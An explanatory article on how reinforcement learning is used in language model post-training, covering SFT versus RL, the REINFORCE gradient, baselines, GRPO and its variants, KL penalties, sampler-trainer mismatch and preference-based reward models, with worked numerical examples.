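# Reinforcement learning in language model post-training: how it works and why its gains are hard to verify

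## Language models, supervised fine-tuning and the place of reinforcement learning

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers first pretrain the network on a vast body of general text, adjusting it to predict what comes next. All later training is called post-training, and it turns a predictor of text into something that answers questions, writes working code or declines a dangerous request. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) traces the term to OpenAI, which first used it prominently in public when it released GPT-4 in 2023.

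Developers have two main post-training methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, some procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Leading models go through both, often more than once.

### Tokens, sampling and temperature

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "Jumps" might be one token, or it might be "jump" followed by "s". *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) uses a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. After the words "The quick brown fox", a model with this vocabulary outputs 32,000 probabilities that add up to 1, one for each token that could come next, and a good model gives "jumps" a high probability. To produce a whole response, a program picks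 one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It repeats this until it picks a special token that marks the end.

Token selection involves chance, so the same prompt can lead to different responses. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over whole responses. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Reinforcement learning researchers call a model seen this way a policy. The model stores no single answer to a question, so supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both work by moving probability from some responses to others.

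Drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. At temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, three candidate tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 keep those probabilities at temperature 1. At 0.5 the probabilities become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 they flatten to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At temperatures close to zero, the program picks the top token nearly every time. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, recommends a temperature of 1.0 for running its V4 models locally.

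DeepSeek pretrained those models on more than 32 trillion tokens. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and it doesn't reliably answer questions even when it has learned the answers. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are an ordinary kind of text.

### Supervised fine-tuning

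The most direct remedy is to train the model on text in which answers follow questions. Developers collect prompts paired with good answers. DeepSeek (2026) describes question-answer pairs for V4 that its research team constructs or annotates, by hand or automatically. Special tokens mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that SFT uses the same loss function as pretraining, with different data and smaller updates. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so that the model learns to produce answers rather than predict what users will ask.

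A loss is a number that training tries to lower. For an example with prompt *x* and answer tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the SFT loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to those tokens:

loss = −ln π(*a*₁ | *x*) − ln π(*a*₂ | *x*, *a*₁) − … − ln π(*a*ₙ | *x*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ₋₁)

Here π is the model's probability, and the bar means "given". Adding logarithms is more convenient than multiplying hundreds of small probabilities, which gives numbers too small to handle. Whatever raises the sum of the logarithms also raises the product of the probabilities.

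Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France and the example answer has three tokens: "Paris", a full stop and the end marker. Before training, the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9.

| Answer token | Probability before | −ln | Probability after | −ln |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| . | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| end marker | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.95 | 0.051 |
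| Whole answer | 0.36 | 1.022 | 0.68 | 0.380 |

The loss has fallen from 1.022 to 0.380, and the probability of the whole answer has risen from 0.36 to 0.68. In a real run, the computer averages the loss over many examples and nudges all the model's parameters to lower that average.

The SFT loss does not depend on whether an answer is true. Before training, the model gave "Paris" a probability of one half as the first token. The other half might have been on "The", the start of the equally correct "The capital of France is Paris", or on "Lyon", which is wrong. The loss for that token is 0.693 in either case. SFT trains the model towards one particular wording, and the quality of the result depends on the people or programs that wrote the examples.

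### Held-out data, benchmarks and pass@1

A low loss on the training examples may only mean that the model has memorised them. Developers therefore keep some examples, called held-out data, out of training and compute the model's average loss on them, called the held-out loss.

Developers measure base models in the same way. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity (the average loss per token) of 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes the test text as a fixed held-out dataset drawn from OpenAI's own codebase, and finds that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Losses are easiest to compare within one family of models. Two models that split text into different tokens make a different number of predictions on the same page,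 so their losses per token aren't directly comparable.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as competition problems with known numerical answers, with a rule for marking the responses. The most common score is pass@1, the share of problems that the model solves with one sampled response to each. Because the result of a single sample depends partly on chance, evaluators often sample several responses per problem and average the results. Unlike held-out loss, which is computed on text that somebody else wrote, pass@1 is based on text that the model generates.

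The score therefore depends on how the model writes, and a pass@1 figure is not very informative without its settings. On problems from the February 2026 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro has a pass@1 of 31.7% when it answers without a long chain of reasoning and 95.2% in the mode that allows the most reasoning.

### Why developers add reinforcement learning

SFT needs a person or another model to write a good answer to every training prompt. That is slow and expensive, and for the hardest problems there may be nobody to ask. Judging answers is often easier. Patel observes that people find it much easier to pick the best of several responses than to write a good one. Answers to a mathematics problem with a known final answer are easier still to judge, because a program can compare the number at the end of a response with the correct one even if no worked solution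 exists. Reinforcement learning takes advantage of this by training on scores for answers, without needing examples of good ones.

Reinforcement learning also uses information that imitation leaves out. According to Lambert, SFT adjusts the model token by token towards a given text, while reinforcement learning from human feedback is based on scores for whole responses and also teaches the model which kinds to avoid. Rejection sampling falls between the two. The developer samples several responses to a prompt, keeps the one that scores best and runs ordinary SFT on it. The scores determine what the model imitates, but the model learns nothing from the discarded responses.

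Post-training usually starts with SFT because reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model already sometimes produces, and a base model that replies to questions with more questions produces few good answers to reward. Preference tuning comes next. It uses judgements from people or another model about which of two responses is better. Some developers do this by reinforcement learning, while others use Direct Preference Optimization, which trains directly on the pairs without the sampling and scoring steps. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer, usually comes last.

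The balance between the stages has varied a great deal. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, Lambert gives roughly 10,000 SFT examples, 33,000 prompts for collecting preferences and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, a 2024 open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million SFT examples and a million preference pairs, but only some 10,000 prompts for RLVR. The order of the stages also varies. For its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek ran SFT on more than 100,000 reasoning samples, then a long stretch of reinforcement learning, then SFT again on about 800,000 samples, most of them filtered from the model's own output, and then more reinforcement learning. The phrase "the model before reinforcement learning" can therefore be ambiguous.

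### A short history

The basic technique is older than these language models. Ronald Williams published REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, in 1992. Policy-gradient methods shift a policy's probabilities towards actions that earned more reward. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games from human choices between clips of play, without access to the game's score. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2019, and Lambert credits their paper with formalising much of the vocabulary still in use. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues used it for summarising text in 2020. Long Ouyang and colleagues used it in 2022 to make InstructGPT follow instructions, and OpenAI trained the first ChatGPT by the same methods, with small changes to data collection.

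For a while after that, many companies doubted that they needed reinforcement learning, and "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was a common phrase. These doubts ended with reasoning models. OpenAI's o1 appeared in September 2024, and that autumn the Tülu 3 team coined the name RLVR. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 with an account of how it had trained the model, which made the method famous. DeepSeek had also trained a related model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without SFT first. The reinforcement learning for R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. That share looks small by later standards. Lambert describes experiments in 2026, run only to study how reinforcement learning scales, that use between 10,000 and 100,000 GPU hours each.

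### Reinforcement learning in the models of 2026

Developers now describe reinforcement learning as a main stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan (2026), calls it the second stage after pretraining, which teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) lists joint reinforcement learning on text and images among the model's main techniques. For V4, released in April 2026, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models by SFT and reinforcement learning, then merged them by distillation, in which a single final model writes responses and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them. Several other developers have adopted similar methods, and Lambert counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten behind NVIDIA's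 Nemotron 3 Ultra.

People looking at the same numbers disagree about how much of a finished model's ability comes from this stage. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many methods on top of pretraining are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that pretraining supplies. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), noticed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss curve barely moves between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concluded that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The two readings are partly compatible, since an ability can be latent in a base model and still take years of work to bring out. But neither separates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of SFT, which is also part of post-training.

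A before-and-after comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning, because the starting model is known and has a score on the same tests. The coding company Cognition took Kimi K3, which had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning for coding, and trained it further with the same method. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports a gain of 5–6 points on many benchmarks. On the four in its main comparison, the scores rose by 5.8, 4.5, 4.5 and 5.8 points.

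Published comparisons are often looser than that. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang et al., 2025) compares R1's 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with DeepSeek-V3's 39.2%, and presents the difference of 40.6 points as an improvement from reinforcement learning. But R1 was trained from V3-Base, the base model, while the V3 in the comparison had been through its own post-training. R1's recipe also included two rounds of SFT. R1-Zero, which had no SFT, scored 71.0%. Reinforcement learning surely produced a large improvement, but the 40.6-point difference doesn't measure it, and the table doesn't give enough information to work out its size.

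Gains from reinforcement learning are arguably harder to verify than gains from supervised fine-tuning. Researchers can check a supervised run directly by measuring the loss on held-out examples, but a higher reward doesn't show that the responses got better or, if they did, that reinforcement learning was the cause.

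## The training loop: sample, score, update

Every step of a reinforcement learning run has the same stages:

1. The program draws a batch of prompts, such as 64 mathematics problems.
2. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt. Each complete response is a rollout.
3. A scoring procedure gives each rollout a number, its reward. In the simplest case the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else.
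4. The program converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better each rollout scored than expected for its prompt.
5. The program adjusts the model's parameters slightly, so that rollouts with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.
6. The adjusted model becomes the current policy, and the cycle starts again with new prompts.

The reward applies to the whole rollout and doesn't indicate which tokens made the answer right or wrong. In the simpler methods, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a 5,000-token solution fails because of a sign error near the end, the update pushes down the probability of all 5,000 tokens, including the correct steps before the error. Sound steps become more likely overall only because, over many rollouts, they appear more often in the ones that succeed.

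### The objective and its gradient

Training tries to maximise the expected reward, which is the average reward of the responses that the policy itself writes. For a prompt *x* this is

J(θ) = Σ π(*y* | *x*) · r(*x*, *y*)

where the sum runs over every possible response *y*, r is the reward, and θ stands for the model's parameters, which determine the probabilities π. To increase J, the program needs its gradient, written ∇J, which lists how fast J changes with each parameter. The reward of a given response doesn't depend on the parameters, so only the probabilities change:

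∇J(θ) = Σ ∇π(*y* | *x*) · r(*x*, *y*)

Nobody can compute this sum directly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁴⁵⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. Sampling can estimate a sum like this, but only if each term contains the response's probability as a factor, because sampling picks responses in proportion to their probabilities. The log-derivative identity supplies the missing factor. The derivative of a logarithm is ∇ln π = ∇π / π, so ∇π = π · ∇ln π, and therefore

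∇J(θ) = Σ π(*y* | *x*) · r(*x*, *y*) · ∇ln π(*y* | *x*) = E[ r(*x*, *y*) · ∇ln π(*y* | *x*) ]

E is the average over responses sampled from the policy. The program can therefore sample a few responses, multiply each one's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and average the results. This method is called REINFORCE, and the later methods all build on it.

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which is the SFT loss with the sign reversed. A REINFORCE step is therefore an SFT step on the model's own rollouts, with each rollout weighted by its reward. The step doesn't require differentiating the reward, so any scoring procedure that returns a number will work, whether it's a program that runs unit tests or a person pressing a button.

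With rewards of 0 and 1, a failed rollout contributes nothing to this estimate. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the estimated gradient is therefore zero unless the batch contains at least one correct response.

### Baselines and advantages

REINFORCE gives the right gradient on average, but any single estimate can be far off, because it rests on a small number of random rollouts. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline *b* from every reward. As long as *b* doesn't depend on the response, this leaves the expected gradient alone, because the term it adds averages to zero:

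E[ *b* · ∇ln π ] = *b* · Σ π · ∇ln π = *b* · Σ ∇π = *b* · ∇(Σ π) = *b* · ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all responses add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their sum has no gradient.

A one-parameter model shows how the baseline affects the noise. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), currently 0.25. The derivative of the log-probability is then 0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for the wrong one. The table gives the update to θ after a single rollout, before multiplying by the step size.

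| Reward if right / wrong | Baseline | Update if right | Update if wrong | Average update | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | none | 0.75 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 1 / 0 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 11 / 10 | none | 8.25 | −2.50 | 0.19 | 4.65 |
| 11 / 10 | 10.25 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The average update is the same in all four rows. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change which answer is better, but without a baseline it makes the noise about 25 times as large as the signal. Using the average reward as the baseline brings the noise back down to 0.22. It also lets the model learn from wrong answers, because a wrong rollout now has a negative advantage, and lowering its probability raises the probability of the right answer.

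The same identity implies that the expected gradient is zero when the reward is constant or independent of the response. However, GRPO's behavior has been more complicated when researchers trained on random rewards.

Methods differ in where they get the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method used for InstructGPT, trains a value function, usually a second copy of the language model that predicts the final reward at each token. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples several rollouts per prompt and uses the average reward of the others as each rollout's baseline. Lambert explains that the rollout's own reward must be excluded because a baseline that includes it depends on the response, so the proof above no longer holds exactly.

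### A GRPO group of eight

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper, also does not use a value function. It samples a group of rollouts for each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each incorrect one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

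If all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group then contributes nothing to the policy gradient, even though it took as much computation to generate as any other. When the policy succeeds on a prompt 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight are all wrong, and at a 1% success rate the figure is 92%. At a 90% success rate, 43% of groups are all correct. A GRPO run therefore learns mainly from prompts of medium difficulty, and the set of such prompts changes as the policy improves.

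Dividing by the standard deviation is the more debatable part of the formula. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it introduces a small bias into the gradient. The division gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all the rollouts got the same reward. If one rollout in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. The absolute values add up to 5.3, compared with 8 for a group split four and four, so the lopsided group has 66% of the even group's influence. Without the division, the totals are 1.75 and 4, and the share falls to 44%.

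A variant called Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right") removes the division. When two of eight responses are correct, its advantages are +0.75 and −0.25. Multiplying these by 8/7 gives the RLOO advantages, +0.86 and −0.29. Lambert sees a drawback in removing the division, because it gives less influence to a hard problem that the model solved only once, which may be one of the most valuable in the batch.

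### Reusing rollouts: the probability ratio and clipping

Generating rollouts is slow, so developers often take more than one gradient step on each batch, typically up to four. After the first step, the policy differs from the one that generated the rollouts, so the REINFORCE formula no longer quite applies. PPO corrects for this with the ratio ρ, a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. Multiplying by such a ratio is called importance sampling, and it allows samples from one distribution to be used in place of samples from another.

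Large ratios can lead to destructive updates, so PPO also limits them. For each token with advantage A, it maximises

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit, and ε is often 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote it, its advantage is +1, and earlier steps on the same batch have raised the probability to 0.13. The ratio is 1.3, the clipped ratio is 1.2, and the smaller of the two is 1.2. That is a constant, so its gradient is zero and this token stops contributing. If the advantage were −1, the smaller value would be −1.3, which isn't a constant, and the update would push the probability back down.

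GRPO uses the same ratio and clipping. If the same software computes both probabilities, the ratio is 1 for every token on the first gradient step after sampling, so a run that takes only one step per batch never clips.

The limits also restrict rare tokens more than common ones. A token with probability 0.9 cannot reach the upper limit, since 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1, but a token with probability 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. If an unlikely word begins a better line of reasoning, the clipped objective raises its probability only in small steps.

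### The KL penalty

Clipping limits how far the policy moves on one batch. A KL penalty limits how far it moves over the whole run. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over responses sampled from the policy. Here π_ref is a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting model. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The objective becomes

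E[ r(*x*, *y*) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the price of moving away from the reference. Unlike most objectives in machine learning, this one has an optimum that can be written down:

π\*(*y* | *x*) = π_ref(*y* | *x*) · exp(r(*x*, *y*)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerators over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting r = β · ln(π\*/π_ref) + β · ln Z into the objective shows why π\* is the optimum. The terms in π_ref cancel, leaving β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π\*.

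Suppose the reference model gives the correct answer with probability 0.1, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.2. The correct answer's probability is multiplied by exp(1/0.2) = 148.4, giving 14.84, while the wrong answers' combined probability stays at 0.9. Dividing by the total, 15.74, gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.94. With β at 1, that probability would be only 0.23.

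The formula also implies that the result depends heavily on the reference model. At the same β of 0.2, a correct answer that starts at a probability of 0.001 ends at 0.13, and one that starts at zero stays there. The probabilities of all responses with the same reward are multiplied by the same factor, so correct answers that differ in wording or method keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model.

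This policy is the best one for the objective, but training may not reach it. Huang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE can take exponentially long even with exact gradients and a good base model, because it can first drive the best responses towards zero probability. To avoid this, they periodically reset the reference to the latest policy. Each stage can then use a large β, which keeps the policy close to its reference and makes the stage easier to solve. The gains compound across stages, so five stages at β = 1, each solved exactly, multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor of 148.4 as one stage at β = 0.2.

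Developers have also relied less on the penalty since they began to train with verifiable rewards. According to Lambert, many programs for training reasoning models turn it off entirely. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective rewards staying close to the starting model.

### What the variants change

The published methods share the REINFORCE gradient. They differ in how they compute advantages, how they limit updates and how they average over tokens.

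| Method | Advantage | Limit on the update | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Reward compared with a learned value function, token by token | Clips each token's ratio, typically to 0.8–1.2 | Needs an extra network |
| RLOO | Reward minus the mean of the other rollouts | None | Subtracts the KL penalty from the reward |
| GRPO | Reward minus the group mean, divided by the standard deviation | Same as PPO | Puts the KL penalty in the loss; averages within each response first |
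| Dr. GRPO | Reward minus the group mean | Same as PPO | Divides every response's loss by the same fixed length |
| DAPO | Same as GRPO | Raises the upper limit to 1.28 | Averages over all tokens in the batch; drops groups with no signal; penalises overlong responses |
| GSPO | Same as GRPO | Clips one ratio for the whole response | Applies the same ratio to every token |

The averaging rule affects how long the model's answers become. GRPO divides each response's loss by the response's length. If one wrong answer has 100 tokens and another has 1,000, each token of the long one is penalised a tenth as much, so a model can drift towards long responses when it doesn't know the answer. DAPO and Dr. GRPO remove this effect in different ways. In DAPO, every token in the batch counts equally, so longer responses have more influence overall. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language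 Models* (2026) describes DAPO, which came from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, as GRPO with four changes. One is a higher upper clipping limit, which lets the probability of unlikely tokens increase more.

GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) uses one ratio for the whole response, because the reward also applies to the whole response. This ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Averaging over hundreds of tokens keeps it very close to 1, so the usual limits are tight, at 0.9997 and 1.0004. CISPO caps the ratio but uses it only as a weight, so every token keeps some gradient, even when its ratio is beyond the limit.

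*Ring-Zero* (2026), an account of training a trillion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning without SFT, compares four of these methods using the same base model, learning rate and data. Rewards rose fastest under CISPO, then DAPO, then GRPO, and instability followed the same order. CISPO and DAPO strengthen the gradient on low-probability tokens, which quickly reduced the share of groups in which every rollout failed but also made the runs more prone to entropy collapse, in which the policy puts nearly all its probability on a few continuations and stops producing varied rollouts. GSPO avoided the collapse but did little to encourage longer solutions.

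It isn't obvious that all this machinery is necessary. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, took GRPO apart and removed one piece at a time. They trained three small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,800 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, using groups of eight. These are the percentages of GSM8K test problems that each model solved:

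| Training | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.5 | 61.1 | 37.9 |
| GRPO | 50.9 | 71.0 | 43.0 |
| GRPO without ratios or clipping | 53.1 | 72.7 | 43.3 |
| GRPO with positive advantages only | 35.6 | 70.6 | 41.3 |
| Raw rewards, no group advantages | 44.7 | 63.6 | 41.1 |
| SFT on the best rollout for each prompt | 14.1 | 67.0 | 41.8 |

Across nine benchmarks and three models, the version without clipping beat full GRPO in 17 comparisons, lost in nine and tied in one. This is good evidence that clipping wasn't helping in these tests, but it only weakly supports the claim that removing it improves results. If each of the 26 untied comparisons were a fair coin toss, the version without clipping would win 17 or more about one time in twelve. The comparisons also aren't independent, because they use the same three models.

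Removing the negative advantages did more damage, at least for the smallest model, whose responses shrank to almost nothing within 20 steps. Training on raw rewards was also worse than GRPO for all three models on GSM8K, which fits the argument about baselines.

The responses in this experiment had at most 512 tokens, and Carrino and colleagues had no hardware for larger models. The newer methods mostly address problems in large models that write very long responses. Lambert observes that GSPO and CISPO both came from organisations training large mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised subnetworks. Lambert adds that smaller academic experiments may benefit less from these methods.

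### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

The derivation assumed that the rollouts come from the policy whose gradient the program computes. In practice, an inference engine such as vLLM generates the rollouts quickly, and a separate training engine such as FSDP or Megatron computes the gradients. Both load the same parameters, but they don't produce exactly the same probabilities.

The simplest cause of the mismatch between the sampler and the trainer is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit number format: (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 comes to 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) comes to 2. The sampler processes tokens one after another and the trainer processes them in parallel, so they add numbers in different orders. Developers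 often increase the mismatch by running the sampler at lower precision to save time.

Another cause is that rollouts can take a long time. A reasoning model may write 100,000 tokens for one problem, and a coding task can run for hours or days. Waiting for the slowest rollout would leave expensive hardware idle. Many systems therefore keep training and accept rollouts generated with parameters that are a few updates old.

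Most of the resulting differences are tiny, but a few are large. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes a sentence by Qwen3-8B that begins "The problem states that". With identical parameters, the training engine's top choice after "states" was a colon and a line break. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that a single token with a large difference can be enough to set off a collapse. The sampler may give that token a probability above 0.4 and the trainer only 0.01, while their probabilities for the other tokens in the response differ by about 0.001 on average.

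The mismatch between training and inference is worst in mixture-of-experts models. These models either use a subnetwork for a given token or skip it, so a rounding difference can change which subnetworks process the token and alter every computation that follows. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch in an ordinary dense model and a mixture-of-experts model in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. In the dense model, the differences were small and looked like rounding error. In the mixture-of-experts model, most were also small, but a long tail of them were very large.

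To measure the harm the mismatch does by itself, *Diagnosing* used VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. The paper trained the same 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model twice with plain REINFORCE, using the same data and reward, but sampled with VeXact in one run and vLLM in the other. The vLLM run improved at first but began to decline after step 280, and its reward on held-out competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached 0.534.

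A GRPO experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model ended similarly, and the usual warning signs were unreliable. In one of the two vLLM setups, the estimated KL divergence between the old and new policies stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps, even though the reward was already falling.

Marek and Ryabinin explain why such small errors build up. Suppose every rollout gets a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. If the sampler and the trainer agree, the expected gradient is zero, by the baseline identity. If they disagree, the identity fails, because it averages the trainer's gradients over the sampler's probabilities. What remains is a push towards the sampler's distribution, which Marek and Ryabinin call drift. With real rewards, the expected update at each token splits into two parts:

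expected update = (average reward) × (drift direction) + covariance of reward and gradient

Only the covariance contains information about which tokens led to higher rewards. The drift continues because the sampler is a slightly distorted copy of the trainer. When the trainer moves towards the sampler, the program copies the new parameters back with the same distortion, so the sampler moves again. If the sampler stayed fixed, the trainer would come to match it and the drift would be harmless. Group-relative advantages shrink the drift but don't remove it, because they average to zero over a whole group but not after each partial response.

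The most direct fix is to make the two engines compute the same probabilities. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes software that makes the probabilities from vLLM and FSDP bit-identical, and reports that this led to faster learning and higher rewards. Exact agreement slows sampling, though, because it rules out some of the shortcuts that make sampling fast. It also doesn't correct the mismatch that arises when rollouts come from an older version of the model.

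Most systems instead correct the gradient by multiplying each token's contribution by the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's. They cap this ratio, often at 2, because a few extreme values would otherwise dominate the update. But a fixed cap treats tokens unevenly. Yu and colleagues show that if the two engines' odds for a token differ by a factor of two, the ratio is 1.9 when the trainer gives the token a probability of 0.1, but only 1.01 when it gives a probability of 0.99. They use a tighter cap when the model is more confident, which gave the best average on five mathematics benchmarks for all three models they tested.

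Marek and Ryabinin's method, score centering, calculates the drift and subtracts it. They tested it on a 30-billion-parameter model with progressively coarser samplers. With 8-bit numbers, training was stable without any correction. At the coarsest setting, score centering reached 30% accuracy on the training problems, capped ratios reached 12%, and everything else ended below 5%. They deliberately made the mismatch severe because under ordinary conditions they struggled to tell the best methods apart in runs within their budget. Their results are therefore better evidence for the explanation than for how often drift ruins a normal run. Lambert says many leading laboratories have quietly reported using the method.

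The mismatch makes it harder to compare two reinforcement learning recipes. One may score higher because its reward or data are better, or because its rounding errors happened to do less damage.

### Training data that change with the model

SFT doesn't have this problem. Developers routinely fine-tune on text from people or other models, which is a far larger mismatch than any rounding error, and training remains stable.

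Mathematically, the methods are closely related. In *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025) write the gradients of SFT, PPO, GRPO and several other methods in a common form, in which SFT is the case where every advantage equals 1. Marek and Ryabinin give the exact conditions under which a policy gradient becomes SFT: correct rollouts have an advantage of 1, wrong ones have an advantage of 0, and the sampler is never updated.

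They then varied these conditions on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, using a sampler that deliberately differed a little from the trainer. When the sampler stayed fixed, training was stable only with advantages of 1 and 0. When the sampler followed the trainer, those advantages were the least stable, and group-relative advantages, which include negative values, were the most stable.

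Negative advantages are dangerous on fixed data because a log-probability has no lower limit. Training can keep lowering the probability of a bad response long after the model has stopped writing it, and can make other responses worse as a result. In the live loop, a response that the model no longer writes soon disappears from the batches, so training stops lowering its probability.

A weakness of the live loop is that early changes affect everything that follows. If the policy happens to find a successful style of solution in the first hundred steps, later batches contain more of it and fewer of the alternatives. While two SFT runs on the same dataset train on the same examples, perhaps in a different order, two reinforcement learning runs on the same prompts train on different text starting with the first batch, unless their random choices are identical.

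The loss is also much less informative than in SFT. In GRPO, the advantages in each group add up to zero and every ratio starts at 1, so apart from any KL penalty, the loss is zero at the start of each batch, whether the model solves 5% of the problems or 95%. Developers instead track the reward, which depends on what the scoring procedure measures.

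## What the reward measures

Training raises whatever number the scoring procedure returns. Developers want that increase to reflect a real improvement, such as in the share of problems the model solves or how useful people find its answers. How closely the score tracks such improvements depends on the kind of reward.

### Reward models trained on preferences

When a user asks for a letter of apology, no program can check whether the result is good. For requests like that, developers collect the pairwise judgements used in preference tuning and train a reward model to predict them. A reward model is usually a language model whose final layer outputs a single score instead of token probabilities.

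The standard formula comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. If the reward model gives two responses the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If the two responses score 2.0 and 0.5, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the response people chose, so it is 0.20 if they chose the first and 1.70 if they chose the second.

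Only the difference between the scores matters, so 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 0.82, and a single score means nothing on its own. If every response's score rises by one point during a run, the reward model's predicted chance that a new response beats the old one is about 73%, but the new responses could still be bad. Scores for different prompts needn't be on the same scale either, because both responses in a training pair answer the same prompt. This is harmless in GRPO, which compares rollouts only within a prompt.

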